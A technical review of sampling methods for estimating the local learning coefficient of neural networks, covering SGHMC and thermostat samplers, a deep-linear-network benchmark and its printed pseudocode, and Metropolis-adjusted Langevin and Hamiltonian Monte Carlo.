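With exact gradients, momentum makes sampling much faster. For a quadratic loss, SGHMC inflates the variance by 1/(1 − ηh/(4 − 2α)), so it can use almost the same η as plain SGLD. In the example with curvatures 10⁴ and 1, a friction of α ≈ 0.012 is just enough to stop the slow direction from oscillating. That direction then relaxes in about 170 steps, compared with 55,000 for plain SGLD and 550 for RMSProp-SGLD at the same 10% step-size error.

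Chen and colleagues found the same advantage on a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.9 and noisy gradients. SGHMC estimated the covariance with lower error than SGLD, and its successive samples were much less correlated. On a million film ratings, however, the two samplers had nearly identical prediction errors (0.8411 and 0.8412).

Mini-batch noise removes most of the gain from momentum in the LLC setting above. To keep the heating of the steep direction within 10%, ηh/α must be at most about 0.0014. Lowering α makes past gradients influence the chain for longer, but their errors also last longer, so η has to fall in proportion. With the best choice of α, the slow direction still takes about 3.6 million steps, compared with about 7 million for plain SGLD and 72,000 for RMSProp-SGLD. An exact correction for the gradient noise would allow steps up to ten times larger. By this calculation,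 a preconditioner helps far more than momentum when gradient noise limits the step size, and momentum helps more when the gradients are nearly exact.

### Letting the friction adjust itself

The correction in SGHMC requires an estimate of V. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats*, avoid estimating it by measuring its effect on the momentum. At the intended temperature, ‖p‖²/d should average η, where d is the number of parameters. SGNHT raises the friction when the momentum is too large and lowers it when the momentum is too small:

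p_(t+1) = (1 − α_t)p_t − η∇U_B(w_t) + √(2α₀η)·ξ_t

w_(t+1) = w_t + p_(t+1)

α_(t+1) = α_t + ‖p_(t+1)‖²/d − η.

The injected noise stays fixed at the level set by the initial friction α₀. If the gradient noise has the same variance V in every direction, the friction settles around α₀ + ηV/2, which balances the injected noise and the gradient noise. Ding and colleagues prove that in continuous time this leaves the distribution of w correct, provided the noise does not depend on w.

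They demonstrate the effect on a one-dimensional density with two peaks, using gradient noise that a friction of 1 balances in their units. With the friction fixed at 0.1, the balance formula gives a temperature of 10, and the samples spread out as in a random walk. With the friction fixed at 10, the temperature is 0.1, and the samples stayed in one peak. The thermostat adjusted the friction to 1 without needing the noise level as an input, and its samples matched the density.

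A second experiment samples the mean of a Gaussian from 100 data points with mini-batches of 10. Here V is about 1,000, so the formula predicts how hot uncorrected SGHMC should run:

| Time step | Friction 1 | Friction 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | T ≈ 6 | T ≈ 1.5 |
| 0.001 | T ≈ 1.5 | T ≈ 1.05 |

Ding and colleagues found that SGHMC was accurate only with the small step and the large friction, while SGNHT was accurate in all four cases. In their larger experiments, on digit images, ratings and text, SGNHT's kinetic energy stayed at its target, while SGHMC's was usually too high.

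### Flat directions mislead the thermostat

A single friction value can control only the average temperature over all parameters. For a quadratic loss with no flat directions, this is enough to estimate the LLC, even when the noise differs between directions. Some directions end up above the target temperature and others below it, but their contributions to the mean loss still add up to d/2.

The thermostat is less effective when the loss is degenerate, because a parameter that does not affect the loss receives no gradient noise but still counts fully in ‖p‖²/d. Suppose that half the parameters are flat and the other half share a curvature with ηh = 10⁻⁴, with α₀ = 0.01 and the same data set and mini-batch size as before. SGHMC without a correction overestimates the LLC by 72%. The thermostat raises the friction to about 0.0136, which lowers the temperature to 0.73 in the flat directions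 and 1.27 in the others, so the estimate is still 27% too high. If nine parameters in ten are flat, the thermostat helps little, and the overestimate is 61%. The average kinetic energy is exactly on target in both cases, so checking it does not reveal the error.

Ding and colleagues' general method avoids this with a d × d matrix of friction values, which is impractical for a network. They report that a single friction value worked well in their experiments, but none of these measured an LLC. A more practical compromise would be a separate thermostat for each layer or group of parameters, although a single layer can contain both flat and steep directions.

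*Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems* (Leimkuhler and Shang, 2015) proposes a more accurate way of taking the steps. With this method, the error in averages that depend only on position, such as the mean loss, shrinks as the fourth power of the time step. The method does not address the uneven heating.

### The pseudocode printed by Hitchcock and Hoogland

The appendix of Hitchcock and Hoogland's paper prints pseudocode for both samplers, and it differs from the originals in ways that change the distribution sampled. In the notation used here, the differences are:

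| Part of the update | Original papers | Hitchcock and Hoogland, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the gradient of U (both samplers) | η | η/2 |
| Momentum that moves w (both samplers) | The new one | The previous one |
| Change in friction (SGNHT) | ‖p‖²/d − η | ‖p‖/d − η |
| Variance of injected noise (SGNHT) | 2α₀η, fixed | 2α_tη, follows the friction |

The factor η/2 on the gradient term by itself doubles the LLC estimate. With k = η/2 and s = 2αη, the balance formula gives T = 2, so the printed SGHMC targets half the intended inverse temperature. Setting α = 1 confirms this, because the drift then matches that of SGLD with step size η, but the noise variance is 2η instead of η. The factor ½ is correct in SGLD and may have been carried over from there. Monitoring the momentum would not expose the error, because p_i² still averages η. Doubling the gradient term fixes the error. Alternatively,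 one can keep the samples and halve nβ in the estimator, which gives an estimate at β/2 and γ/2.

The printed update moves w with the previous momentum, which matters at larger step sizes. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, this update is stable only if ηh < 2α, whereas the original order allows ηh up to 4 − 2α. At α = 0.1, these limits are 0.2 and 3.8. Even when it is stable, the printed update can sample at too high a temperature. With ηh = 0.05, a direction that should contribute 0.5 to the LLC contributes 1.34 under the printed update and 0.51 under the original one. The result depends strongly on α, which Hitchcock and Hoogland's table of hyperparameters omits.

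The unsquared norm gives the thermostat the wrong target. The friction stops changing when ‖p‖ = dη, which makes the average p_i² equal to dη², or dη times the intended value. With ten million parameters and η = 10⁻⁶, the momentum would settle at ten times its proper temperature. If dη is below 1, the friction instead keeps rising, because the noise grows with the friction and keeps the momentum from cooling below its normal level. For the same reason, restoring the square alone would not be enough. Mini-batch noise would always leave the momentum slightly too hot, so the friction would rise indefinitely. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators* (2016) restates SGNHT with the squared norm and a fixed noise level, as Ding and colleagues do.

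These discrepancies are in the printed text, and the benchmark code may not have them. Hitchcock and Hoogland obtained accurate estimates from both samplers on their smaller networks, which would be surprising if every estimate were doubled. This evidence is not conclusive, because they chose the step size that gave the best accuracy, and a chain too short to reach equilibrium can offset a temperature that is too high. The documentation of Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package* gives an SGNHT with the full step on the gradient, a squared norm and fixed noise. It has its own misprints, writing the parameters where the momentum belongs and defining the divisor as the number of samples when it should be the number of parameters. The documented sampler offers a bounding box instead of a localizing term.

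An implementation of either sampler is easy to test on a quadratic loss. With d parameters, exact gradients, a small step and γ = 0, the estimate should be d/2. An implementation with the halved gradient term would return d.

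## How the mini-batch samplers compare where the true value is known

A test on a quadratic loss can reveal that a sampler runs at the wrong temperature, but a quadratic loss with positive curvature lacks the degenerate directions that make λ hard to estimate in a network. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a harder test from deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the exact LLC is known. They used it to compare plain SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD did best on large networks, mainly because they tolerate a wider range of step sizes. SGHMC and SGNHT gave the best overall estimates on small networks.

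### Networks with a known LLC

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying it by the single matrix B = W_N···W_1. In the benchmark, every layer is a square matrix of the same width, and the training data are outputs of a target matrix B plus Gaussian noise. Many different sets of layers multiply to the same B and so fit the data equally well, but they can have different values of λ.

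Hitchcock and Hoogland test the samplers at two types of optimum. At a "special" optimum, every layer has the same rank as B, and all the layers discard the same directions. No other way of factoring B is more degenerate, so λ takes its smallest possible value, for which Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024. At a "generic" optimum, each layer has its own rank and discards its own directions. Computing λ there requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows so quickly with width and depth that the method only works for small networks.

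For example, with two layers of width 100 and a target of rank 20, λ is 4,200 at a special optimum and 5,000 at an optimum where one of the two layers is invertible. A nondegenerate minimum with the same 20,000 parameters would have λ = 10,000.

Hitchcock and Hoogland start with layers that contain only zeros and ones. They then multiply neighbouring layers by random invertible matrices and their inverses, which removes the obvious pattern of zeros but leaves λ unchanged. They keep the singular values of these matrices between about 0.6 and 1.65 so that the weights stay numerically well behaved.

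The first version of the paper, from July 2025, did not separate the two types of optimum. It drew the layers at random, lowered the rank of about half of them, and applied Aoyagi's formula to the result. The formula gives the wrong λ when the optimum is not the most degenerate one. In the example above, if one layer drops to rank 20 and the other stays invertible, the formula gives 4,200 although λ is 5,000, so a perfect sampler's estimate would appear 19% too high. The revised version avoids this problem, so its results are the ones to cite.

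Every sampler uses the settings assumed in the earlier noise calculations (a million data points, mini-batches of 500 and β = 1/log n), with γ = 1. A single chain starts at the known optimum and runs for 50,000 steps, of which the first 90% are burn-in. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose to run more networks instead of more chains, and used 100 networks of each size. According to the July 2025 version, 100 runs take about 7 hours on an H100 GPU for the largest networks and under an hour for the smallest, so adding another sampler to the benchmark is practical.

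### Accuracy across step sizes

The main measure is the relative error (λ̂ − λ)/λ, averaged over networks of the same size. Every sampler brought this average close to zero at some step size. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the others.

At the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged and returned no estimate, so the average covers only the runs that survived. If runs on the networks with the steepest losses diverge first, as the stability limit predicts, the surviving runs come from an easier set of networks, and their average makes SGLD look more accurate than it is.

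An average error near zero can also hide large errors of opposite sign. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore plot the average error against its standard deviation across networks, leaving out every step size at which 10% or more of the runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD again did best, with estimates that varied less from network to network for a given average error.

RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD have a clear lead on networks with 1 million and 10 million parameters. At 100,000 parameters they still appear better, but less clearly. At 100 million they remain ahead, by a narrower margin than at 10 million. The results are available only as plots, so they are enough to rank the samplers but not to measure the advantage precisely.

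All sizes ran for 50,000 steps with the same mini-batch size, and the ranking may depend on both. Gradient noise limits the step size under these settings, and the earlier calculation for a quadratic loss suggests that preconditioning helps far more than momentum in that case. With much larger mini-batches, SGHMC and SGNHT might do as well as the preconditioned samplers.

Some of the variation between estimates may come from the reference loss, which the estimator subtracts, rather than from the samplers. The formula in the July 2025 version computes this loss on the first mini-batch instead of the full data set. The label noise in that version has variance ¼ per output, so for a network with 100 outputs, the loss at the optimum varies between mini-batches with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Multiplying by nβ, about 72,000, gives an error of about 11,000 in the estimate, whereas λ for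 a square network of width 100 cannot exceed 5,000. The code may well do something more sensible than the printed formula. A reimplementation of the benchmark should compute the reference loss on the full data set, or evaluate w* on the same mini-batches as the samples so that most of the label noise cancels.

### Preserving the order of the true values

Many applications only need to know whether the LLC rises or falls during training. For these, a sampler whose estimates are always 30% too low is as good as an exact one. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also computed an order preservation rate, the proportion of pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true values. Random guessing would score 50%.

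On the larger networks, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD ordered the estimates correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. The order became correct at smaller step sizes than these two samplers needed for accurate values. One would expect this from chains that are too short, because if every estimate reaches a similar fraction of its final value, the estimates are too low but in the correct order.

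The networks in a size class have different widths, which makes them easier to rank by λ. For a square deep linear network of width d, λ lies between d²/4 and d²/2, so a network more than √2 times as wide as another has the larger λ regardless of rank and depth. In the 10-million class of the July 2025 version, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000. If each network has one width drawn uniformly from that range, width alone determines the order of just over half of the pairs and is a good guide to the order of many others. Someone who follows a single network through training has to detect much smaller differences in λ between parameters of the same architecture. A high order preservation rate in this benchmark is necessary for that purpose but far from sufficient.

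### Small networks favour the momentum samplers

The comparison between special and generic optima uses smaller networks because the exact λ at generic optima can't be obtained for larger ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size with the best average accuracy for each sampler and each type of optimum. Only SGHMC's step size differed between the two types.

| Sampler | Special optima (more degenerate) | Generic optima (less degenerate) |
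|---|---|---|
| SGHMC | Accurate, more scatter | Accurate, less scatter |
| SGNHT | Accurate, more scatter | Accurate, less scatter |
| Plain SGLD | Too low, more scatter | Similar to SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSProp-SGLD | Slightly too high at most, more scatter | Systematically too high, less scatter |
| AdamSGLD | Slightly too high at most, more scatter | Systematically too high, less scatter |

SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across generic and special optima combined. At generic optima, even plain SGLD did about as well as they did, while both adaptive samplers overestimated λ. This is serious evidence against treating RMSProp-SGLD as the best choice everywhere. Apart from the transformer test described below, the evidence for it comes from special optima. The ranking at special optima changes with size, and nobody knows whether the ranking at generic optima does too.

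The result for SGHMC and SGNHT also depends on whether the code follows the printed pseudocode, which would make both samplers sample at twice the intended temperature.

Slow exploration probably explains why plain SGLD underestimates the coefficient at special optima. In a direction where the loss grows as w², samples at nβ = 72,000 have a mean squared distance of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ from the minimum. Where the loss grows as w⁴, the distance is about 1.3 × 10⁻³, or 180 times larger. A chain with the same step size in both directions therefore needs roughly 180 times as many steps to spread out in the flatter one. When Hitchcock and Hoogland increased the step size, which should speed up exploration, accuracy barely improved and more runs failed numerically.

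The overestimation by the adaptive samplers remains unexplained. Both samplers omit the correction term for a preconditioner that varies with position, which pushes estimates upwards. In the one-dimensional worst case, however, the relative error from this omission grows as the loss becomes more degenerate, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. The same upward error may occur at both types of optimum, but at special optima the chains are still too short, and the resulting downward error may partly cancel it. Running the chains at special optima for ten times as long would test this. If the estimates rose well above the true values, cancellation would be the likely explanation. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (Rensmeyer and Niggemann, 2025) addresses the underlying theoretical question for Bayesian neural networks, but does not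 explain the specific pattern in the benchmark.

### Samplers that fail visibly

RMSProp-SGLD fails abruptly at large step sizes, and the failure is easy to see: the loss shows large spikes, and the estimate jumps to values orders of magnitude above half the number of parameters, which no LLC can exceed. AdamSGLD declines gradually, without a clear sign in its loss trace.

Hitchcock and Hoogland count the abrupt failure of RMSProp-SGLD as an advantage. When the true value is unknown, a practitioner has to choose the step size from the chain's behaviour. With RMSProp-SGLD, one can raise the step size until the chain breaks and then reduce it. With AdamSGLD, one could settle on a step size that gives a smooth trace but an estimate that is much too high. This is a good reason to prefer RMSProp-SGLD, even though the two are similarly accurate in the benchmark.

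Knowing the breaking point is not enough to decide how far to reduce the step size, though. For a quadratic loss with exact gradients, half the largest stable step still doubles the contribution of the steepest direction, and a tenth of the largest stable step leaves an error of about 11% in that direction. Gradient noise can add further error.

Every sampler in the comparison fails silently when the step is too small. A trace that is still climbing at the end of the run reveals the failure, but slow directions may contribute so gradually that the trace looks flat.

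### An attention head in a transformer

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared plain SGLD with RMSProp-SGLD on a small attention-only transformer with four layers, eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 75,000 steps on text from the Pile, a public collection of documents, and estimated the LLC of individual attention heads at several points during training. For each estimate, the sampler varied only the weights of one head and held the rest of the network fixed.

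The comparison covered four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³, with results shown for one head in the third layer. The curves of LLC against training time agreed better across step sizes with RMSProp-SGLD than with plain SGLD, and the loss traces had far fewer spikes. At the largest step sizes, RMSProp-SGLD returned no value, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate one without warning.

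The true LLC of this attention head is unknown, so the experiment measures how stable the estimates are, not how accurate. Stable estimates can all be wrong, as when a sampler barely moves from w* and so returns nearly the same estimate at every step size. The shared grid of step sizes also complicates the comparison. Because RMSProp-SGLD rescales its steps, a nominal step of 10⁻³ produces different movements in the two samplers, and the grid may suit one better. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that the advantages carry over to other architectures. The experiment is consistent with that, but one head in one small transformer is weak evidence for a general claim.

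### How two errors can add up to a correct estimate

Every sampler reaches zero average error at some step size, but this doesn't show that any of them draws from the right distribution. Small steps bias the estimate downwards and large steps bias it upwards, so if the chain stays stable in between, the estimate has to match the true value at some step size.

The earlier example with log-posterior curvatures 10⁴ and 1, where each direction should contribute 0.5, illustrates this. With plain SGLD, exact gradients and the benchmark's schedule of 50,000 steps and 90% burn-in, the expected contributions are:

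| Step size | Steep direction | Slow direction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.13 |

At the middle step size the total is exactly right, but only because the 12% errors in the two contributions cancel. This cancellation depends on the loss's curvature. If the slow direction has curvature 0.1 instead of 1, λ is still 1, but the same step size gives an estimate of 0.66.

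Tuning a sampler on networks with known answers therefore does not guarantee accuracy on other networks. Nearly constant, correct estimates over a wide range of step sizes are much stronger evidence than a correct estimate at one step size, because errors of opposite sign rarely cancel across many step sizes. The width of the accurate range is therefore the most useful result in the benchmark, and it favours the adaptive samplers at special optima in large networks. The comparison at generic optima reports only the best step size for each sampler, so it is weaker evidence of how the momentum samplers would perform when the answer is unknown.

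### What deep linear networks leave out

Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that deep linear networks are only one class of degenerate model. These networks have no inactive ReLU units, for example, and whether a unit is inactive depends on the data as well as the weights. In a ReLU network, two units with identical incoming weights create another degeneracy, because only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Deep linear networks may also favour RMSProp-SGLD, because their output is linear in each weight separately, which can keep the omitted correction term small.

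The benchmark also starts every chain at the parameter that generated the data. In practice, w* comes from training and may not be a minimum, especially at an early checkpoint. If the loss still falls in some direction, the chain can move to parameters with a lower loss than L_n(w*), which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. The benchmark does not test how the samplers compare in that situation.

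The 2026 paper *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that computes the exact local λ of any polynomial in two variables. The algorithm repeatedly changes coordinates and reads λ from the Newton polygon, a figure drawn from the polynomial's exponents. It always terminates within a known number of steps. These polynomials provide known values for testing samplers on many shapes of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack, and each test takes very little computation. However, they can't show how a sampler behaves in high dimensions.

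### Later use and newer samplers

RMSProp-SGLD has been used more widely since the benchmark appeared, but this does not show that its estimates are accurate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how strongly individual pieces of text influence a language model at different stages of training. This work is not independent of the benchmark, because Hoogland led the research and Hitchcock advised on hyperparameter calibration.

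Other researchers have adopted RMSProp-SGLD without repeating the comparison. Elliott and colleagues use it to estimate the LLC in reinforcement learning. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the largest network in the benchmark.

That paper sets the stability constant a to 0.1, which may leave little preconditioning. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over nine billion parameters, each component is about 10⁻⁵, so √v changes the divisor √v + a by about 0.01%. Unless the gradients are far larger than this, the sampler is practically plain SGLD with a step size ten times the nominal one, and the benchmark's results for RMSProp-SGLD do not apply to it.

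*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a = 10⁻³ for its models of granular materials. It chooses settings that appear to give stable loss traces at every checkpoint, and lists the robustness of this procedure as an open question. The procedure makes use of the fact that RMSProp-SGLD fails visibly, but with only 200 estimation steps a trace could look stable before the samples have spread out along the slow directions.

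*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) studies a sampler that keeps the target distribution correct without needing friction to balance its injected noise. If mini-batch errors behave like that noise, they could replace it instead of heating the samples as they do in SGHMC. The paper covers Bayesian neural networks in general, and running the sampler on deep linear networks would show whether it also gives accurate LLC estimates when most directions are flat.

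## Samplers with an accept-or-reject step: Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The benchmark on deep linear networks compared only samplers that accept every step, so step-size error affected every estimate. An accept-or-reject step removes this error. After each proposed move, the sampler compares how probable the old and new points are under the tempered posterior, and sometimes rejects the move and stays at the old point.

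The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) are standard samplers in statistics. MALA accepts or rejects each Langevin step, while HMC accepts or rejects a whole trajectory simulated with momentum. Both target the correct distribution at any step size. However, each decision requires computing the loss on the full data set, and the accept-or-reject step does not speed up a slow chain. For LLC estimation, these samplers are mainly useful on small models, where they can serve as a reference for methods that need less computation.

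### Metropolis-adjusted Langevin

As before, U(w) is minus the logarithm of the density to sample. One iteration of MALA has three parts:

1. Propose w′ = w − (η/2)∇U(w) + √η·ξ, with the gradient computed on all n data points.
2. Compute the ratio a = [e^(−U(w′))·q(w|w′)] / [e^(−U(w))·q(w′|w)]. Here q(y|x) is the density of proposing y from x, which is proportional to exp(−‖y − x + (η/2)∇U(x)‖²/(2η)).
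3. Move to w′ with probability min(1, a). Otherwise stay at w and count w once more in the average.

The accept-or-reject step leaves the target unchanged because the probability flow from w to w′ is, up to a constant, the smaller of e^(−U(w))·q(w′|w) and e^(−U(w′))·q(w|w′). Swapping w and w′ gives the same number, so the flows in both directions are equal.

For a quadratic loss with U = ½hw², the ratio simplifies to

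log a = −(ηh²/8)·(w′² − w²).

MALA therefore accepts every move towards the minimum and rejects some moves away from it. Without the test, the step-size error described earlier would raise this direction's contribution to the LLC from ½ to ½/(1 − ηh/4), or 0.67 at ηh = 1. MALA gives the correct 0.50 at the same step size and rejects only about 8% of proposals in this one-dimensional case.

MALA also works with a constant preconditioner A. *Optimal Preconditioning and Fisher Adaptive Langevin Sampling* (Titsias, 2023) rewrites the ratio of the q terms so that it needs A and the two gradients but not the inverse of A.

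### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC draws a fresh momentum r from a standard normal distribution and then follows the Hamiltonian motion for L steps. Each step uses the leapfrog method with a time step δ:

r ← r − (δ/2)∇U(w)

w ← w + δ·r

r ← r − (δ/2)∇U(w).

At the end of the trajectory, HMC computes the energy error

Δ = U(w_L) + ½‖r_L‖² − U(w_0) − ½‖r_0‖²

and accepts w_L with probability min(1, e^(−Δ)). Exact Hamiltonian motion would conserve the energy, so Δ measures only the error from finite steps. The test needs no q terms because the leapfrog method is reversible and preserves volume. With L = 1, HMC is the same algorithm as MALA with η = δ².

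HMC can accept long trajectories because the energy error need not grow with their length. For U = ½hw², the leapfrog method exactly conserves r² + h(1 − δ²h/4)w². The energy error after L steps is therefore (δ²h²/8)(w_L² − w_0²), which stays bounded when δ²h < 4. Above that limit, the trajectory diverges and HMC rejects it.

Choosing the trajectory length is harder than choosing the time step. A direction with curvature h oscillates with period 2π/√h. If the trajectory lasts exactly one period, the direction returns to its starting point every time and never mixes. *Adaptive Tuning for Metropolis Adjusted Langevin Trajectories* (Riou-Durand, Sountsov and colleagues, 2022) describes this resonance as a common weakness of HMC for distributions with several scales. It is especially harmful for the LLC because the chain starts at w*, so a resonant direction would stay at its minimum and contribute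 zero to the estimate. Half a period has the same effect, since it only turns w into −w. Drawing the trajectory length at random for each iteration avoids this.

Riou-Durand and colleagues study another remedy, which adds friction and fresh noise within the trajectory and then accepts or rejects the trajectory as a whole. An older method tests every leapfrog step separately and reverses the momentum after each rejection, so the chain often retraces its path. Testing only once also leads to more accepted moves, because increases and decreases in energy partly cancel over the trajectory.

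The No-U-Turn sampler chooses the trajectory length automatically, which leaves the user little to tune. It extends the trajectory forwards or backwards at random, doubling its length each time, until the two ends start to move towards each other. It then picks a point from the trajectory in a way that preserves the target distribution. Riou-Durand and colleagues note that well-tuned HMC with random trajectory lengths can be more efficient, and that the No-U-Turn sampler's recursive doubling is awkward to run on many parallel chains.

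In a degenerate network, the No-U-Turn rule can use most of its leapfrog steps to move parameters that do not affect the loss. With γ = 1, such a parameter moves in a potential of curvature 1 and turns back after a time of about π. If steeper directions require a step size of δ = 0.0026, this takes about 1,200 leapfrog steps. If these parameters account for most of the total distance, the trajectory continues until they turn back, even though they contribute nothing to λ.

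### Many dimensions and the start at w*

MALA and HMC accept or reject all parameters together, so small errors in many directions add up to a low acceptance rate. For d directions of equal curvature h, MALA's average acceptance rate is approximately 2Φ(−√(d(ηh)³)/8), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Titsias follows the common practice of adjusting the step size η until the rate is about 0.574. This gives ηh ≈ 2.7/d^(1/3), or 0.027 for a million directions.

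At ηh = 0.027, uncorrected Langevin dynamics would overestimate the LLC by only 0.7%. The accept-or-reject test thus matters least for large networks, because any step size with a reasonable acceptance rate is small enough to make the bias negligible. An uncorrected full-batch sampler could use steps 13 times larger and still keep its error within 10%. HMC's work per independent sample still grows with dimension in this setting, but as d^(1/4) rather than MALA's d^(1/3).

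Starting the chain at w*, as LLC estimation normally does, makes rejections much more frequent. The chain then starts at the minimum in every direction, so every proposal from there moves outwards in all of them. For d equal directions, log a is about −d(ηh)²/8. With a million directions and ηh = 0.027, this is about −90, so in practice the chain would never leave w* and the estimate would be exactly zero. Running the chain without the accept-or-reject test during burn-in and switching the test on afterwards avoids this.

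### Slow exploration of degenerate directions

Removing the step-size error does not change how far a sampler has to travel. In the benchmark's setting (nβ ≈ 72,400), a random walk needs about 180 times as many steps to explore a w⁴ direction as a w² direction. Moving in a straight line reduces this number considerably. The following figures assume that the narrow direction limits each step to a length of 0.0026:

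| Excess loss in the direction | Standard deviation | Steps as a random walk | Steps in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.0026 | 1 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.035 | 180 | 13 |
| w⁶ | 0.087 | 1,100 | 33 |
| None (only the penalty, γ = 1) | 1 | 145,000 | 380 |

MALA moves as a random walk, so it needs as many steps as uncorrected Langevin dynamics, and more if it rejects many of them. HMC keeps its direction during a trajectory, and its advantage over MALA grows as the loss becomes more degenerate.

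If the wide and narrow directions coincide with individual parameters, a constant diagonal preconditioner removes the difference in width. Riou-Durand and colleagues set it from each parameter's estimated variance. Titsias instead uses the inverse of the average outer product of the gradients of log π, which he proves is optimal by his criterion. For a Gaussian, this matrix equals the covariance. For w⁴, it implies a scale of 0.030, compared with 0.035 from the variance, so either choice would work here. His algorithm learns the full matrix while it runs, which requires computation of order d² per step and restricts it to small models.

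No constant preconditioner works for K = w₁²w₂² on the square [−1, 1]², where the minima form a cross. At a given w₂, the posterior for w₁ has a width of 0.0026/|w₂|, so the arm along the w₂ axis is 0.0026 wide at its end and roughly twenty times wider near the centre. Both parameters have the same distribution, so a preconditioner based on their variances gives them equal step sizes.

A time step of 0.026 would suit the middle of the cross, but at that step the leapfrog method becomes unstable where |w₂| exceeds 0.2, and HMC would reject almost every trajectory that goes farther out. A chain that stayed within 0.2 in both coordinates would give an estimate of 0.35, compared with 0.42 for a perfect sampler on the whole square and a true λ of 0.5. A time step of 0.0026 is stable everywhere but wastes computation in the middle.

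Momentum also helps less along the arms than their length suggests. As a particle moves outwards, the arm narrows, and the particle's sideways oscillation speeds up and takes energy from its forward motion. The energy of a fast oscillation grows in proportion to its frequency, which here is proportional to |w₂|. On average, the oscillation starts with an energy of 1 and the forward motion with ½, so a typical trajectory increases |w₂| by about half before it turns back. Getting from the centre to the end of an arm would take about seven such trajectories if they all headed outwards, and considerably more if their directions were random.

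Faster exploration can also take the chain out of the neighbourhood that the LLC describes. In the earlier example K = w₁²w₂⁴, a chain that starts at (0, ½) leaves this neighbourhood when it reaches the axis w₂ = 0, where λ is lower. At (0, ½) the posterior for w₁ is about 0.01 wide, so a trajectory with steps of that length could reach the axis in about 50 steps, while a random walk could take up to about 2,000. If HMC gives a lower estimate than SGLD, one should therefore check how far each chain moved from w* before concluding that SGLD was wrong.

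### The cost of using all the data

Lau and colleagues sampled their larger deep linear networks with mini-batch runs of 50,000 steps and 500 examples per step. Such a run uses 25 million examples, equivalent to 25 passes through a data set of a million. MALA uses the whole data set at every step, so 50,000 steps take 50,000 passes, 2,000 times as many. A single HMC trajectory with 50 leapfrog steps takes 50 passes.

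The comparison is less one-sided when λ is large, because a few independent samples are then enough. If nβK follows the Gamma(λ, 1) distribution and λ = 1,000, a single sample has a relative standard deviation of about 3%, and the average of ten samples has a relative standard deviation of 1%. If each 50-step HMC trajectory gave an independent sample, ten samples would take 500 passes after burn-in, or 20 times the compute of the mini-batch run. In high dimensions, though, the time step has to be small, and 50 steps are often too few to give an independent sample.

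An incidental benefit of full-batch sampling is that the accept-or-reject test computes L_n(w) on all the data. The estimator can use that value with the exact L_n(w*), so neither term contains mini-batch noise.

With a smaller data set, each pass takes less compute, but the sampler measures something different. With 10,000 data points and β = 1/log n, nβ falls from 72,400 to about 1,090. The mean excess loss, λ/(nβ), becomes 67 times larger, so the estimate describes the loss at a much coarser scale. Keeping nβ at 72,400 would require β ≈ 7, and at that value the random differences between L_n and L would dominate.

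### Why mini-batches do not work well in the test

The accept-or-reject test is hard to run on a mini-batch. The test needs the change in nβL_n to within about one unit, because the change appears in an exponent. A mini-batch gives an estimate of the average change in the loss, and scaling that estimate by nβ multiplies its error by the same factor.

If the covariance of single-example gradients equals the Hessian, as assumed earlier, the error in the estimated change has variance nβ·ηh/|B| for a step with noise variance η in a direction of curvature h. With the benchmark's settings, this is 145ηh. At ηh = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.8 for one direction and 120 for a thousand. Reducing the 120 to 1 would take a mini-batch of about 7 million examples, more than the data set contains.

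This error does not average out over many steps, because the acceptance probability depends on the exponential of the change, so even an unbiased estimate of the change gives biased acceptance probabilities. If the error is Gaussian with known variance s², subtracting s²/2 from log a restores the balance between forward and backward moves, but the test then rejects most moves when s is large. Even for a proposal that leaves the density unchanged, the acceptance rate is 2Φ(−s/2), which is 6% at s = 3.8 and practically zero at s = 120.

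*Decentralized Bayesian Learning with Metropolis-Adjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) has the same difficulty because each computer in its network holds only part of the data. It approximates the change in energy with a second-order Taylor expansion. This approximation is poor when the loss is degenerate. At the minimum of w⁴, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so the expansion would give no change for a step of any size.

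### The acceptance rate as a check on SGLD

Lau and colleagues consider a direct accept-or-reject test ineffective or inefficient for mini-batch samplers, but they recommend calculating MALA's acceptance probability along an SGLD chain without using it to accept or reject steps. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95 and suggest that calculating it once every twenty steps is enough. Their printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low is backwards, because a smaller step raises acceptance.

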